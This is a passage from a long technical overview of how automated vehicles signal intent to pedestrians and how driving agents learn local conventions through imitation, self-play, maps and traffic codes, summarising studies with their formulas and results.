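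A frontal brake light works like the brake lights at the back of a car, coming on when the vehicle starts to slow and going off when it stops slowing. It doesn't tell pedestrians what to do. Eisele and Petzoldt (2024), in *Effects of a frontal brake light on pedestrians' willingness to cross*, point out that its message is true for everyone who sees it. This holds even if the vehicle hasn't detected them. However, the light doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will keep slowing.

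In one experiment, 48 people in Germany watched 56 short videos of an approaching car and rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 10. One group saw cars with a magenta brake lamp and knew what it meant. The other group had never heard of the lamp and saw the same cars without one. When the car braked, the group with the lamp was more willing to cross at every distance analysed. When it did not brake, that group was less willing to cross than the other. They had apparently learned to treat an unlit lamp as a warning. That is useful if every car has the lamp, but in mixed traffic it could make people slower to trust an older car that is braking normally. An earlier experiment by Petzoldt and colleagues found some evidence of this, as people took longer to notice the braking of cars without lamps when other cars had them.

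### A cyan band that pulses when the vehicle yields

Designers often choose cyan for external displays because it has no established meaning in traffic, although some shades look green. The light band in *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) runs around all four sides of the vehicle, so pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can all see it. It begins to pulse slowly when the vehicle intends to yield, but it gives no instruction to go.

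*A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026) used another version as a benchmark. This version pulses once every 1.25 seconds (0.8 Hz). A car that brakes steadily from 50 km/h over 60 metres takes 8.6 seconds to stop, so a pedestrian would see about seven pulses. She could see the first while the car was still travelling at almost 50 km/h, when its braking is hardest to notice.

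In *eHMI for All*, 40 people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality, with and without the band. The driver faced a deadlock at a junction without signs, where German priority rules left each of three cars waiting for another. With the band, participants felt safer, trusted the automated vehicles more and reported less mental effort, and these benefits did not differ significantly between roles. However, Colley and colleagues tested only situations in which the automated vehicle yielded, so the band was always correct and the experiment could not show what people would do if it were wrong.

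The benchmark, which combined the pulsing band with a screen showing "eyes" that turned toward pedestrians, did less well against other displays. Cumbal and colleagues asked people online to sketch their own designs and build on one another's ideas, then compared the results in videos of an automated bus. A design made from the most popular suggestions came first for both speed of response and user experience. One that combined participants' inventions with an expert's ratings came second, although the team had expected it to be the easiest to understand. The team noted a consistent preference for familiar, standardised signals. Cyan has no existing meaning, which prevents some misreadings but also gives people no clue to what it signals the first time they see it.

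### Tuning a display with its users

Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*, used software to search for a good design. The software could change the display's levels of red, green and blue, transparency, flash rate, width, height and position, and the loudness of a spoken "Stopping". Each of 37 participants repeatedly crossed a virtual road, with a new design each time. After every crossing they rated the display for safety, trust, predictability, mental effort, acceptance and looks, and the software recorded how long they had taken to set off.

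The first five designs were the same for everyone and covered a wide range of possibilities. A statistical model then used the participant's ratings to predict how she would rate designs she hadn't seen, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. In each of the next 15 rounds, the software chose a design by balancing refining what had already worked against trying designs whose predicted ratings were uncertain. Since the most attractive display might not be the easiest to understand, the method ends with a set of best compromises, called a Pareto front, in which no design can improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

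The compromises pointed to a loud voice and a cyan display that covered the whole front of the vehicle and flashed about three times a second. The display was far larger than the benchmark band and flashed almost four times as fast. But each participant judged one yielding vehicle at a time, which favours whatever is easiest to notice. On a street with a dozen automated vehicles, the flashing displays and loud voices could easily interfere with one another.

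### Displays that respond to the pedestrian

A display could instead stay off until it is needed. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, use speeds and distances to estimate how strongly the pedestrian and the vehicle each lean toward going first. If p and v are these two estimates, each between 0 and 1, then

cooperation score = p(1 − v) + v(1 − p).

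If p and v were independent probabilities, the score would be the chance that exactly one of the pedestrian and the vehicle goes. When the pedestrian is at 0.95 and the vehicle at 0.05, the score is 0.905 and the display stays off. The score falls to 0.18 when both are at 0.9 and about to go, or when both are at 0.1 and waiting. The drivers at the one-lane bridge can fail in the same two ways. If the score is below 0.9 and the pedestrian and the vehicle are inclined to do the same thing, the display shows WALK if the vehicle is yielding and DON'T WALK if it is not.

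The team tested the responsive display in virtual reality with 32 people told to cross as quickly as they safely could. When the vehicle yielded, an encounter lasted 10.1 seconds on average without a display, 8.8 seconds with one that always came on at 25 metres, and 7.6 seconds with the responsive one. The responsive display came on in every one of these trials, so any advantage over the fixed one came from its timing. When the vehicle did not yield, the responsive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. Participants also reported paying more attention to their surroundings with the responsive display than with the fixed one.

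Sun and colleagues fitted their model to 275 encounters from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, and ran the test at a university in Shanghai. The model worked there, but they did not compare it with one fitted to Chinese pedestrians. Where people approach the kerb differently, as they did in Athens and Munich, the same model could predict a conflict that isn't there. A display that depends on recognising intention therefore still requires learning local behaviour, which a universal signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

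### Whether displays are a gimmick

De Winter and Dodou's article, subtitled "gimmick or necessity", gives three arguments against displays and five in favour, without reaching a verdict. The first objection is the motion view, that people already manage without explicit signals. De Winter and Dodou also object that designers can't agree on basics such as colour or whether to use text. One survey had found 70 different concepts by mid-2019, and they raise the possibility that all this work reflects researchers' creativity more than a real problem. They also warn that displays can distract or confuse people, or lead them to rely on a light instead of watching the car.

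Some of the evidence from real streets supports the sceptics. Cefkin and colleagues tried a light strip in a busy city, and pedestrians often didn't notice it. In a similar study, Shutko and colleagues found that people didn't look at the vehicle more often when it had a display. The pedestrians in the first study said they liked the idea and would pay more attention once they were used to it. Their prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would.

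Crashes provide the best evidence against the claim that people need only a vehicle's motion to judge what it will do. Habibovic and Davidsson examined 56 collisions at European junctions between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. This shows that reading movement can fail badly, but not that a display would have prevented the crashes. De Winter and Dodou note that a vehicle that reliably detected people and slowed for them might also have prevented them.

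Supporters also cite surveys in which people say they want displays. In a study by Forke and colleagues, 30 pedestrians encountered an automated shuttle with a display. Seventeen called the communication necessary, eight called it helpful but unnecessary, and five saw no need for it. But 14 of the 30 said it made no difference to how well they understood or could predict the shuttle, so some people want a display even though it doesn't help them do either.

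### Addressing one person in a crowd

Suppose an automated vehicle slows for a man at a crossing and turns on the light band on its bumper. A woman 20 metres nearer to the vehicle sees the light and thinks it is for her. A human driver could look at the man or point to him, but the light looks much the same to the man and the woman.

One solution is to show only messages that are true for everybody. The frontal brake light does this, since the vehicle is braking no matter who is watching. But Cumbal and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians most wanted confirmation that the vehicle had detected them, and a message for everybody can't provide that confirmation. Eyes that turn toward one person can, though such displays work less well when many people are close together. Messages on a phone or in augmented-reality glasses could reach one person reliably, but only if she carries the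 device and the vehicle can connect to it.

Several automated vehicles might also signal different messages to the same pedestrian at once. In 2022, de Winter and Dodou considered addressing one person an unresolved problem. Researchers have worked on it since, and Tran and colleagues count 43 studies of encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, but they still list it as a challenge.

### Where the field agrees

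In their review, Tran and colleagues asked whether the field is converging, diverging or stalling, and found signs of all three. Researchers increasingly agree on simple visual cues that show what the vehicle is doing or intends to do, without telling people how to respond. They still disagree about whether displays are necessary and what form they should take. Tran and colleagues also criticize small laboratory studies that test another light bar and add little.

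The review proposes asking when a display is needed, for whom and in what form. A signal that adds nothing at a traffic light might help in a car park, or help a child more than an adult. The review recommends a minimal signal that would be the same worldwide, with optional additions for particular places and groups. This is a reasonable compromise, but there is little evidence that one signal would work worldwide. Only ten of the studies focused on culture, and 173 of the papers had first authors based in Germany, more than twice as many as any other country. Virtual-reality experiments also tend to give clearer, more positive results than trials with physical vehicles.

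### Standards, laws and what robotaxis show

No international standard yet sets a single signal for yielding. The ISO guidance of March 2025 covers purpose-built driverless vehicles and treats communication channels as optional. It also warns that a standard way of braking may work well in some regions and confuse people in others. Toyota's safety research centre, which contributed to the document, stresses that a vehicle's movement can also communicate, which might reduce the hardware needed.

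The table shows the main rules as of late 2025, according to Tran and colleagues. SAE is an engineering standards body. The UN regulation comes from the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose working groups are also discussing signals for automated vehicles.

| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | Recommended practice, 2019 | Marker lamps that show automated driving is on |
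| UN Regulation 149 | Regulation | Allows only white symbols in road projections |
| Singapore's rules for automated vehicles | Law, 2024 | Distinctive lighting for automated mode |
| Chinese national standard | Draft, 2023 | Marker lamps for automated driving |
| US and Canadian Standard 108 | Regulations | Colours, positions and flash patterns of vehicle lamps |

Most of the rules written for automated vehicles concern marker lamps, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise ones. A marker lamp shows that software is driving, but not whether the vehicle will yield. A pedestrian who sees one may know not to look for a driver's face, but she still has to judge from the vehicle's movement whether to cross. Regulators have gone furthest in standardising these lamps, although experiments most strongly support showing whether the vehicle will yield.

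Robotaxi companies have adopted few of the designs that researchers test. Waymo introduced a roof dome with lights in 2020 to help riders find their car. By 2023, the dome could also show symbols warning of a pedestrian crossing or of people getting in or out, and messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely deployed displays on the vehicles of Baidu Apollo or Pony.ai in China, but caution that public information about Chinese fleets is sparse. WeRide uses an ordinary horn, in keeping with local traffic culture.

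## The view that agents must learn from local people

A display gives people a new signal to learn, but the vehicle still has to interpret the signals they already use. Some researchers and companies think it can learn those signals only from the people who use them.

The strongest argument for this view is that a convention depends on what the people in a population expect of one another, so somebody has to observe that population to learn it. At the one-lane bridge, either meaning of a headlight flash would work, and the right one depends only on what drivers in that country expect.

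More training in simulation doesn't teach an agent which convention local people follow. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten software agents to reach goals on a grid of streets without colliding, and repeated the training 20 times. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Each group did well among its own members, but an agent moved into a group with the other convention scored lower. Nothing in the training favoured either side, so more of it would not have made the agents more likely to suit a particular country.

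Second-hand accounts are an unreliable substitute for observation. The Highway Code doesn't describe how all British drivers use headlight flashes, and Norman's story about headlights in Mexico may be out of date.

Pedestrians' habits also vary. *Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany*, a review by Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, reports that pedestrians in a Japanese study needed a gap of about 16 seconds to consider a crossing safe, while German studies found 5 to 6 seconds at the same speed limit. A vehicle that had learned only from Germans might see a woman in Japan let a ten-second gap go by and conclude that she didn't want to cross. The review argues that developers should account for such differences in both training and evaluation.

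The argument has a gap because it shows only that somebody must observe the population. That person could write down what they saw, and a vehicle's software could learn from the text.

### From recordings to a policy

To prepare its vehicle for a new city, a company might first record traffic there with its own cars, roadside cameras or drones. A drone captures everyone's path but no faces. Cameras on a car can pick up a pedestrian's head and hands, though parked vans and other traffic often block the view.

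Software then uses the video to estimate each road user's position and speed several times a second. From close footage it can also estimate gaze and pose, meaning the positions of the head, arms and legs. For drivers, gaze is probably the least reliable of these estimates, because the camera has to film through the same reflections that hindered AlAdawy and colleagues' participants.

The software should also work out what each person could see. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, built a model that imitates human drivers for testing automated vehicles. They removed from its input any vehicle the imitated driver couldn't see. Otherwise the model might attribute a driver's braking to a car hidden behind a lorry, and learn to react to vehicles that a human driver couldn't see.

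The company now has pairs, each made up of what a person observed and what they did next. Imitation learning searches for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise Σ log π_θ(a | o).

Here o is an observation, a is the action the person took, and π_θ(a | o) is the probability the policy gives that action. The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, which training gradually changes to increase the sum over all the pairs.

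Suppose the recordings include 100 drivers who saw a flash at a narrow bridge, and 80 drove on while 20 waited. If the policy drives on with probability p, the sum is 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.8. The policy therefore learns to drive on after 80% of flashes. It also copies the 20 drivers who waited, whether they were being careful or had misread the signal.

A company expanding abroad usually already has a policy, which it can fine-tune by continuing the training on local recordings. Retraining on the old and new recordings together may achieve little. Suppose that drivers proceed after 95% of headlight flashes in 10,000 British recordings, and after 10% in 100 Mexican recordings. A policy that can't distinguish the two countries will learn from the combined set to proceed after 94% of flashes. Fine-tuning on the Mexican recordings alone will shift its response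 much further, and if the fine-tuning is brief, the policy will keep most of its steering and braking ability.

Brief fine-tuning can help a model adapt to a new place. Hu and colleagues trained their model at one American junction, then fine-tuned it with a single pass through recordings from another. They compared five features of the encounters there, such as how long drivers took to adjust their speed. Depending on the feature, the single pass closed between a quarter and three-quarters of the gap to a model trained fully at the second junction.

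Before launch, the company has to check the result on recordings it held back, then in simulation, and then on the road with someone ready to take over. An average score can hide bad mistakes. Hu and colleagues' model and an established rival had similar average errors in vehicle position, 0.57 and 0.59 metres. But Hu and colleagues' model matched real traffic much more closely on how fast vehicles were approaching or separating at the end of an encounter, scoring 0.028 against the rival's 0.214 on a measure where zero is a perfect match.

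Imitation alone scored only 0.657 on that measure. The researchers explain that most of the recordings show ordinary driving, so the few risky moments have little influence on training. They improved the score by adding a second stage that made small corrections to the imitated movement and was rewarded when encounters unfolded in ways common in real traffic.

### What companies do in a new city

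Waymo's preparations in Tokyo and London follow roughly this order. Taxi drivers from Nihon Kotsu began manually driving Waymo's cars in April 2025, in seven central wards of Tokyo according to The Robot Report. Ichiro Kawanabe, chairman of the taxi app GO and a director of Nihon Kotsu, said in a March post by Waymo (2026) that the aim was to provide the driving data needed to adapt the software to the city.

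By September 2026 Waymo's cars were driving themselves, with Nihon Kotsu's crews supervising. The company's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* says the cars have "learned the streets like a local", but that validation is still under way.

By late January 2026, people had been manually driving a fleet of 24 Waymo cars in London for two months, according to Eastern Eye. A Waymo manager said the cars were learning local nuances, including zebra crossings. The area covered 19 boroughs (Euronews, 2026). Local professionals eventually drove tens of thousands of miles. Engineers used this mileage to train the software in a simulated London before it began driving on real streets with specialists at the wheel, according to an April post by Waymo (2026).

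Some of what Waymo's cars learn has little to do with signals. In City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the company's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, says they time their journeys to model how much traffic each road can carry. Self Driving Cars 360 reports that he also said flashing lights mean different things in different cities, though he seems to have been talking about emergency vehicles. Waymo trains its cars to recognise hand gestures, and in unusual situations a car can ask a remote operator for confirmation. Asking could work at an accident scene, where the car has time to wait, but when another driver flashes their lights at a narrow bridge, the car may have only a few seconds to respond.

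Wayve has published figures on its system's performance abroad. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the British-trained model at first lagged in the United States, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400 hours. In Japan, a month of local data doubled the system's score on the company's internal metric (UKTN, 2025).

These gains show that local data is valuable, but not that the model learned unspoken signals. The American behaviours that EV Magazine lists are four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short slip roads. Much of this behaviour follows from written rules or road layouts, so a vehicle could improve greatly at all three and still misread a wave. The article also doesn't define its measure of performance.

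According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone, which complicates the case for local learning. This result is compatible with the bridge arithmetic, because a model can use road signs and the side of the road people drive on to learn a different response for each country. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company has also driven one model through 90 cities, under human supervision, without retraining it for any of them. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of those cities, which suggests that a vehicle can manage much ordinary driving without local demonstrations.

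### Working out the convention while driving

A vehicle could also arrive with a guess about the convention and revise it as it meets local drivers. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "flash means you go" and 0.1 to "flash means I am going". A driver who flashes yields 95% of the time under the first convention and 10% of the time under the second.

The vehicle sees a driver flash and then drive on without yielding. This is 5% likely under the first convention and 90% likely under the second, a ratio of 18. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting odds by that ratio, so the odds for "I am going" rise from 1:9 to 18:9, or 2:1. Each further driver who flashes and doesn't yield multiplies the odds by another 18.

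| Drivers who flashed and did not yield | Odds for "I am going" | Chance that the next one yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 87% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 648 to 1 | 10% |

After three encounters, the vehicle's uncertainty is close to zero. A fixed policy would respond to the fourth flash exactly as it did to the first.

The first encounter is dangerous because the vehicle still expects the driver to yield, though by its own estimate there is a 13.5% chance that the driver won't. If driving on saves ten seconds when the driver yields, it saves time on average only if meeting the other car head-on causes less than about 64 seconds of delay. A crash is far worse than that, so the vehicle should hold back at the first flash even though it is 90% sure of the convention. It can still learn by watching what the driver does, or by watching two other drivers work out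 who goes first. A fleet could share these observations, so that only one of its vehicles would have to learn the city's convention from scratch.

But holding back can also make the evidence misleading. A British driver might flash to let an automated vehicle cross the bridge first, wait, and then go when the vehicle doesn't move. The vehicle could count this as support for the Mexican convention, because the driver flashed and didn't yield. It needs to record how long the driver waited as well as who went first.

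The calculation also assumes that everyone in the city follows the same convention, which the Australian survey gives reason to doubt. Suppose 60% of drivers mean "you go" and 40% mean "I am going". With the probabilities above, 61% of drivers who flash will yield. Each observation will then favour "you go" slightly on average, and after 100 flashes the vehicle will typically be almost certain that a flash means "you go", even though 40% of drivers mean the opposite. Estimating the share of drivers who use each convention would avoid this false certainty.

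### Guiding self-play with a few observations

Imitation needs many recordings because the policy must learn everything from them, including how to steer. Self-play can teach steering without any recordings, but it may settle on the wrong convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two in a method they call observationally augmented self-play. The agents practise with one another in simulation, and training adjusts each agent's policy to increase

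reward in self-play + λ Σ log π(a | s).

The second term is the imitation objective again, applied to a small sample of actions, a, that members of the real group took in situations, s. The number λ sets how much the sample counts. The method assumes that the group follows some stable convention, so the agent only has to find which one. Ideally the agent would list every stable convention and choose the one that makes the sample most probable, but in complicated settings there are too many to list.

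Training often ends in whichever convention the agents started near. The starting points that lead to a convention are its basin of attraction. For a simplified learning rule, Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of the group's convention and, with the right observation, enlarges it. The proof covers games in which an agent has more reason to follow a convention the more closely its partner follows it, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

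In the traffic game, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent, and could see only nearby agents. The researchers trained new agents with a few observations and placed each one among nine agents that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the newcomer to learn which side of the road to drive on. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations drove badly because they contained too little information about how to reach a goal.

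In a second experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to reach it. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and pairs who had trained separately couldn't understand each other. Imitation alone worked for the speaker, who only had to match three goals to three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn to move, while augmented self-play succeeded with relatively few observations.

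The third experiment used a stag hunt, in which two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point or meet at a stag worth 5 points to both. An agent that goes to the stag alone gets nothing, so ordinary self-play settled on plants in every run. Given a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, the newcomer often learned to hunt with them. Observing local agents can therefore help a newcomer join a convention that it would almost never discover by itself, even when that convention is better for everyone.

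Few later papers study how agents can adopt an existing convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) builds on the method and notes that most research had studied conventions that agents invent among themselves. It states that starting from a model trained on data from the existing convention can only improve the chance of learning the right policy. This is a broader claim than the original proof, which covered one class of games.

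All the partners in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments were software agents, and none had a reason to deceive the newcomer. The researchers leave complex settings with humans, and partners whose interests partly conflict, for future work. The Romanian gangs who flashed their headlights to cause crashes would violate the method's assumptions.

### How many recordings contain a flash

Twenty observations were enough in the traffic game partly because nearly every moment of driving shows which side of the road people use. Headlight flashes are much rarer. Lee and colleagues saw two in 701 encounters with pedestrians, so a company would need about 7,000 encounters on similar streets to collect 20. One car meeting 200 pedestrians a day would take five weeks, but 24 such cars would take less than two days. Drivers may flash more often at narrow bridges, so the company could put a camera at one.

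Rare signals are therefore harder to learn but still learnable, at least if the convention holds across a whole city. The company has to find the flashes in its recordings and give them extra weight in training, or the far more common examples of ordinary driving will outweigh them.

### Behaviour without meaning

A recording shows that a driver flashed their headlights and what happened next, but not what the driver meant. An Australian driver who flashes and drives on may be claiming priority or warning of a speed camera. In the language experiment, the sample for the speaker included the goal as well as the symbol, whereas a roadside camera records the flash but not the driver's goal.

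What happens after a signal often makes its meaning clear, and the vehicle may only need to know whether the other driver will yield. When the meaning remains unclear, a skilled local driver can help. If a Tokyo taxi driver at the wheel of a Waymo car sees another driver flash their headlights and waits, her response shows how an experienced person interpreted the signal. She could also explain it, although the companies describe the crews' contribution as driving data and supervision. Professional drivers may be more careful than most people in the city, so their driving is a better guide to how to read signals than to how other people will drive.

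### Copying bad habits

Imitation also reproduces common habits that are unsafe or illegal. In one German study cited by Hell and colleagues, 3.1% of pedestrians crossed on red at the first of two consecutive crossings, such as those with an island between them, and 39% did at the second. A delivery robot trained to imitate them would learn to cross on red at the second about four times in ten.

A company can avoid much of this by separating what its agent predicts people will do from what the agent itself does. An automated car needs to know that pedestrians at the second crossing often ignore the light, because it may have to brake for them, but it can know this without ignoring lights itself. Hu and colleagues' model reproduces people's risky behaviour, which makes it useful for testing, but even they subtracted points when its vehicles came too close to others. Waymo says it adds a separate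 safety check before its car carries out a learned decision.

The separation is harder to maintain when a local habit settles who goes first. If drivers in a city routinely flash their headlights to give up their legal priority, a car that never accepts may leave everyone waiting, but one that always accepts relies on a signal with no legal force. The company can confirm from recordings that the habit exists, but it still has to decide whether its vehicles should take part.

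### Where a locale ends

Learning from local people requires deciding who counts as local. Hell and colleagues found no studies that directly compared compliance in Japan and Germany, so they used comparisons between Japan and France, assuming that northern French pedestrians behave much like Germans. They left out other Asian countries because safety and compliance vary so much among them. Both choices are understandable in a review, but a company that chose its training regions this way would be guessing which people behave alike.

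Agents may need to learn from areas much smaller than a country. Hu and colleagues' model, trained at one American junction, matched behaviour at a second junction less well than a model trained at the second. Drivers' willingness to slow varied more between types of crossing within Munich than between cities. Some of these differences come from road layout, which a general model can learn to recognise. But if two streets with the same layout have different conventions, the model would need recordings from both.

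Smaller locales also mean fewer examples in each. A city that yields 20 headlight flashes in two days might yield only one in a single district, so the company would have to use evidence from neighbouring districts without assuming that they are identical. Even perfect boundaries would not determine what a particular driver means, because people keep their habits when they travel, and a British tourist who flashes at a bridge in Mexico is probably still offering to wait.

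## The view that maps, written rules and general models are enough

Recording local drivers takes months, and a company that recorded every district separately might never finish. Some researchers think a vehicle can do without most of these recordings. How people drive depends heavily on lanes, junctions, speed limits and which side of the road they use, and a company can get all of this information from maps and traffic codes before its first car arrives.

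Lee and colleagues' observations in Munich give this view some support. Drivers there slowed far more often at zebra crossings than elsewhere, and a map shows where those crossings are. Some habits that look cultural may also come from the road itself. Where a street is too narrow for two cars, drivers have to take turns whatever country they are in. A vehicle that practised on such streets might learn to take turns without watching local drivers, and it wouldn't pick up their bad habits.

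### Practising on a map of the new city

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using a method called NOMAD. In their main experiment, they moved a driving policy from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where people drive on the left.

They first trained a policy to imitate drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston. They then built a simulator of Singapore from its lane-level map, speed limits and traffic density. For each piece of the map, a program created eight scenes by placing vehicles on the lanes and giving each one a starting speed and a goal further along the road. Copies of the Boston policy controlled all the moving vehicles and practised for a billion steps, which took 72 hours of graphics-processor time.

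The team used no Singaporean driver's path in training, but it used some summary figures from local recordings. The map had no speed limits, so the team substituted the highest starting speed recorded in each piece. It estimated traffic density from vehicle counts in the same data. Wang and colleagues argue that posted limits and traffic sensors would serve as well. Large errors in the density estimate affected the results, but moderate ones made almost no difference.

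A vehicle earned 1.0 for reaching its goal, lost 0.75 for a collision and lost 0.75 for leaving the road. Nothing in the reward concerned priority or courtesy. With so simple a reward, a policy might learn to reach its goals in ways no human would, so training also penalised it for departing from the Boston policy. The full objective was to maximise

J_PPO(θ) − λ · average of D_KL(π⁰(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o)).

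As before, o is an observation and π_θ is the policy in training. J_PPO is the part that learns from rewards, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. For each action a that a vehicle tried, it adds

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A).

A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and worked out well, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the training objective, but raising it further in that round does not. This prevents a few lucky outcomes from changing the policy too much at once.

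The other term is the penalty. π⁰ is the Boston policy, which stays fixed, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL = Σ π⁰(a|o) log [π⁰(a|o) / π_θ(a|o)].

Suppose the Boston policy would brake in some situation with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1. A new policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37. One that brakes only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8, about ten times as much. Giving up something that Boston drivers usually do therefore brings a large penalty, and the policy will do it only where the rewards make up for it, as when keeping right in Singapore leads to head-on collisions. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Wang and colleagues used 0.08 for every pair of cities, after finding that with higher values the policy drove more like a human but reached fewer goals.

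### Results in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh

The team tested the policies on 800 other scenes recorded in Singapore. Success meant coming within two metres of the goal in nine seconds. The realism score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the vehicles' speeds, gaps and positions on the road matched those of the human drivers in the recordings.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
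|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.679 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Singapore drivers' own actions, rounded to those the simulator allows | 88% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's scores span a range because the team saved versions throughout training, and the versions that reached the most goals drove slightly less like people. A typical version with a success rate above 90% had a realism score of about 0.765.

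Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Runs that failed after the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% of all runs to 0.9%, and runs that timed out fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. Failures involving a collision were already rare, at 3.9%, and fell to 0.7%. The collision figures don't include every collision, because the simulator let a vehicle continue after hitting something, and it could still reach its goal and count as a success.

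NOMAD also worked in the other direction, cutting the failure rate of a Singapore policy in Boston from 63.3% to 13.6%. In Pittsburgh, the best versions of a Singapore policy succeeded in 80% to 86% of runs.

Further experiments examined where the gains came from. Vehicles trained only by self-play on the Singapore map, without the Boston policy as a starting point and anchor, reached 99% of their goals, but their realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70. Practising in Boston instead of Singapore improved the policy's driving in Singapore, but it still did much worse than NOMAD. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic drove on the right raised the original Boston policy's success only from 42% to 44%, so the change of side was evidently a small part of the problem.

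NOMAD's improvement looks less like adaptation to Singapore given that the Boston policy succeeded in only 56% of runs in Boston itself. Its success rate was 14 percentage points lower in Singapore, and NOMAD raised it by about 50 points, so much of the practice must have corrected general weaknesses in the policy's driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of their imitation policies to the small number of recordings. Still, practice in Boston should have corrected general weaknesses just as well, and it left the policy far behind NOMAD, so the Singapore map did contribute something.

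The most important comparison for this view is between NOMAD and a policy that had local demonstrations. That policy first imitated drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes, then practised by self-play with the same rewards and amount of computing as NOMAD. It did only modestly better. On this test, a map and self-play were enough to learn most of what local drivers could teach.

### Reading the traffic code

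A map leaves out many rules, such as whether a driver may turn at a red light. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to supply such rules. LLaDA receives a driving plan in words, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, LLaDA finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan using those paragraphs.

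In one example, a vehicle's plan, based on Californian rules, is to turn right at a red light in New York, and somebody honks. The handbook prohibits the turn, so the new plan is to wait. In another, drivers behind a vehicle in the left lane of a German autobahn keep honking at it, and LLaDA's advice is to move right because the left lane is for overtaking.

These examples are the best evidence that written rules can help a vehicle interpret an explicit signal. The rules helped because the other drivers were complaining about something the vehicle had done wrong, which the code covers. At a narrow bridge, though, neither driver has broken a rule. Under the Highway Code, a headlight flash only lets others know you are there, so looking it up would not help a vehicle decide whether the other driver means to wait.

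LLaDA's advice could also be wrong about the law. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a German motorway, LLaDA's advice was to move to the right, as an American driver would. German drivers in slow traffic have to open a corridor between the leftmost lane and the lane beside it, so a driver in the leftmost lane should move left.

The measured benefit was tiny. Li and colleagues trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. In a survey of 24 people, 83% found the advice very or extremely helpful, and 70% thought it strictly followed the local law.

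Li and colleagues considered LLaDA too slow to run continuously in a moving vehicle and found it sensitive to errors in the description of the scene. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but newer ones also have trouble with local rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions never named the country, so a model had to work it out from signs, number plates and road markings. The open-source models' accuracy on the same kind of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries, and most of their errors came from not knowing the rule rather than misjudging the picture.

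Giving the models the relevant rule closed much of the gap. But their accuracy fell sharply when the rule came from the wrong country or was buried in a long document covering several countries, because they followed the text without checking it against the scene. Ma and colleagues then trained a model to give the same answers without the handbook as it had given with it. The retrained model did as well as or better than the original did when given the correct rule.

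The written-rules approach can probably work for written rules. Ma and colleagues based their questions only on situations in which national traffic codes differ in what they allow, how strictly authorities enforce them or what road features they cover. A better model would answer more of these correctly, but it couldn't learn what a wave means from a code that doesn't mention waving. It might have learned it from blogs and forums, but such second-hand accounts disagree about what a headlight flash means in Britain, so they could give a vehicle little more than a first guess about the local convention.

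### Large models trained in many countries

Wayve trains one large driving model on recordings from many places so that a new city will hold few surprises. According to a company release carried by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan in February 2026, the model had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without fine-tuning for any of them. Its training data came from over 70 countries.

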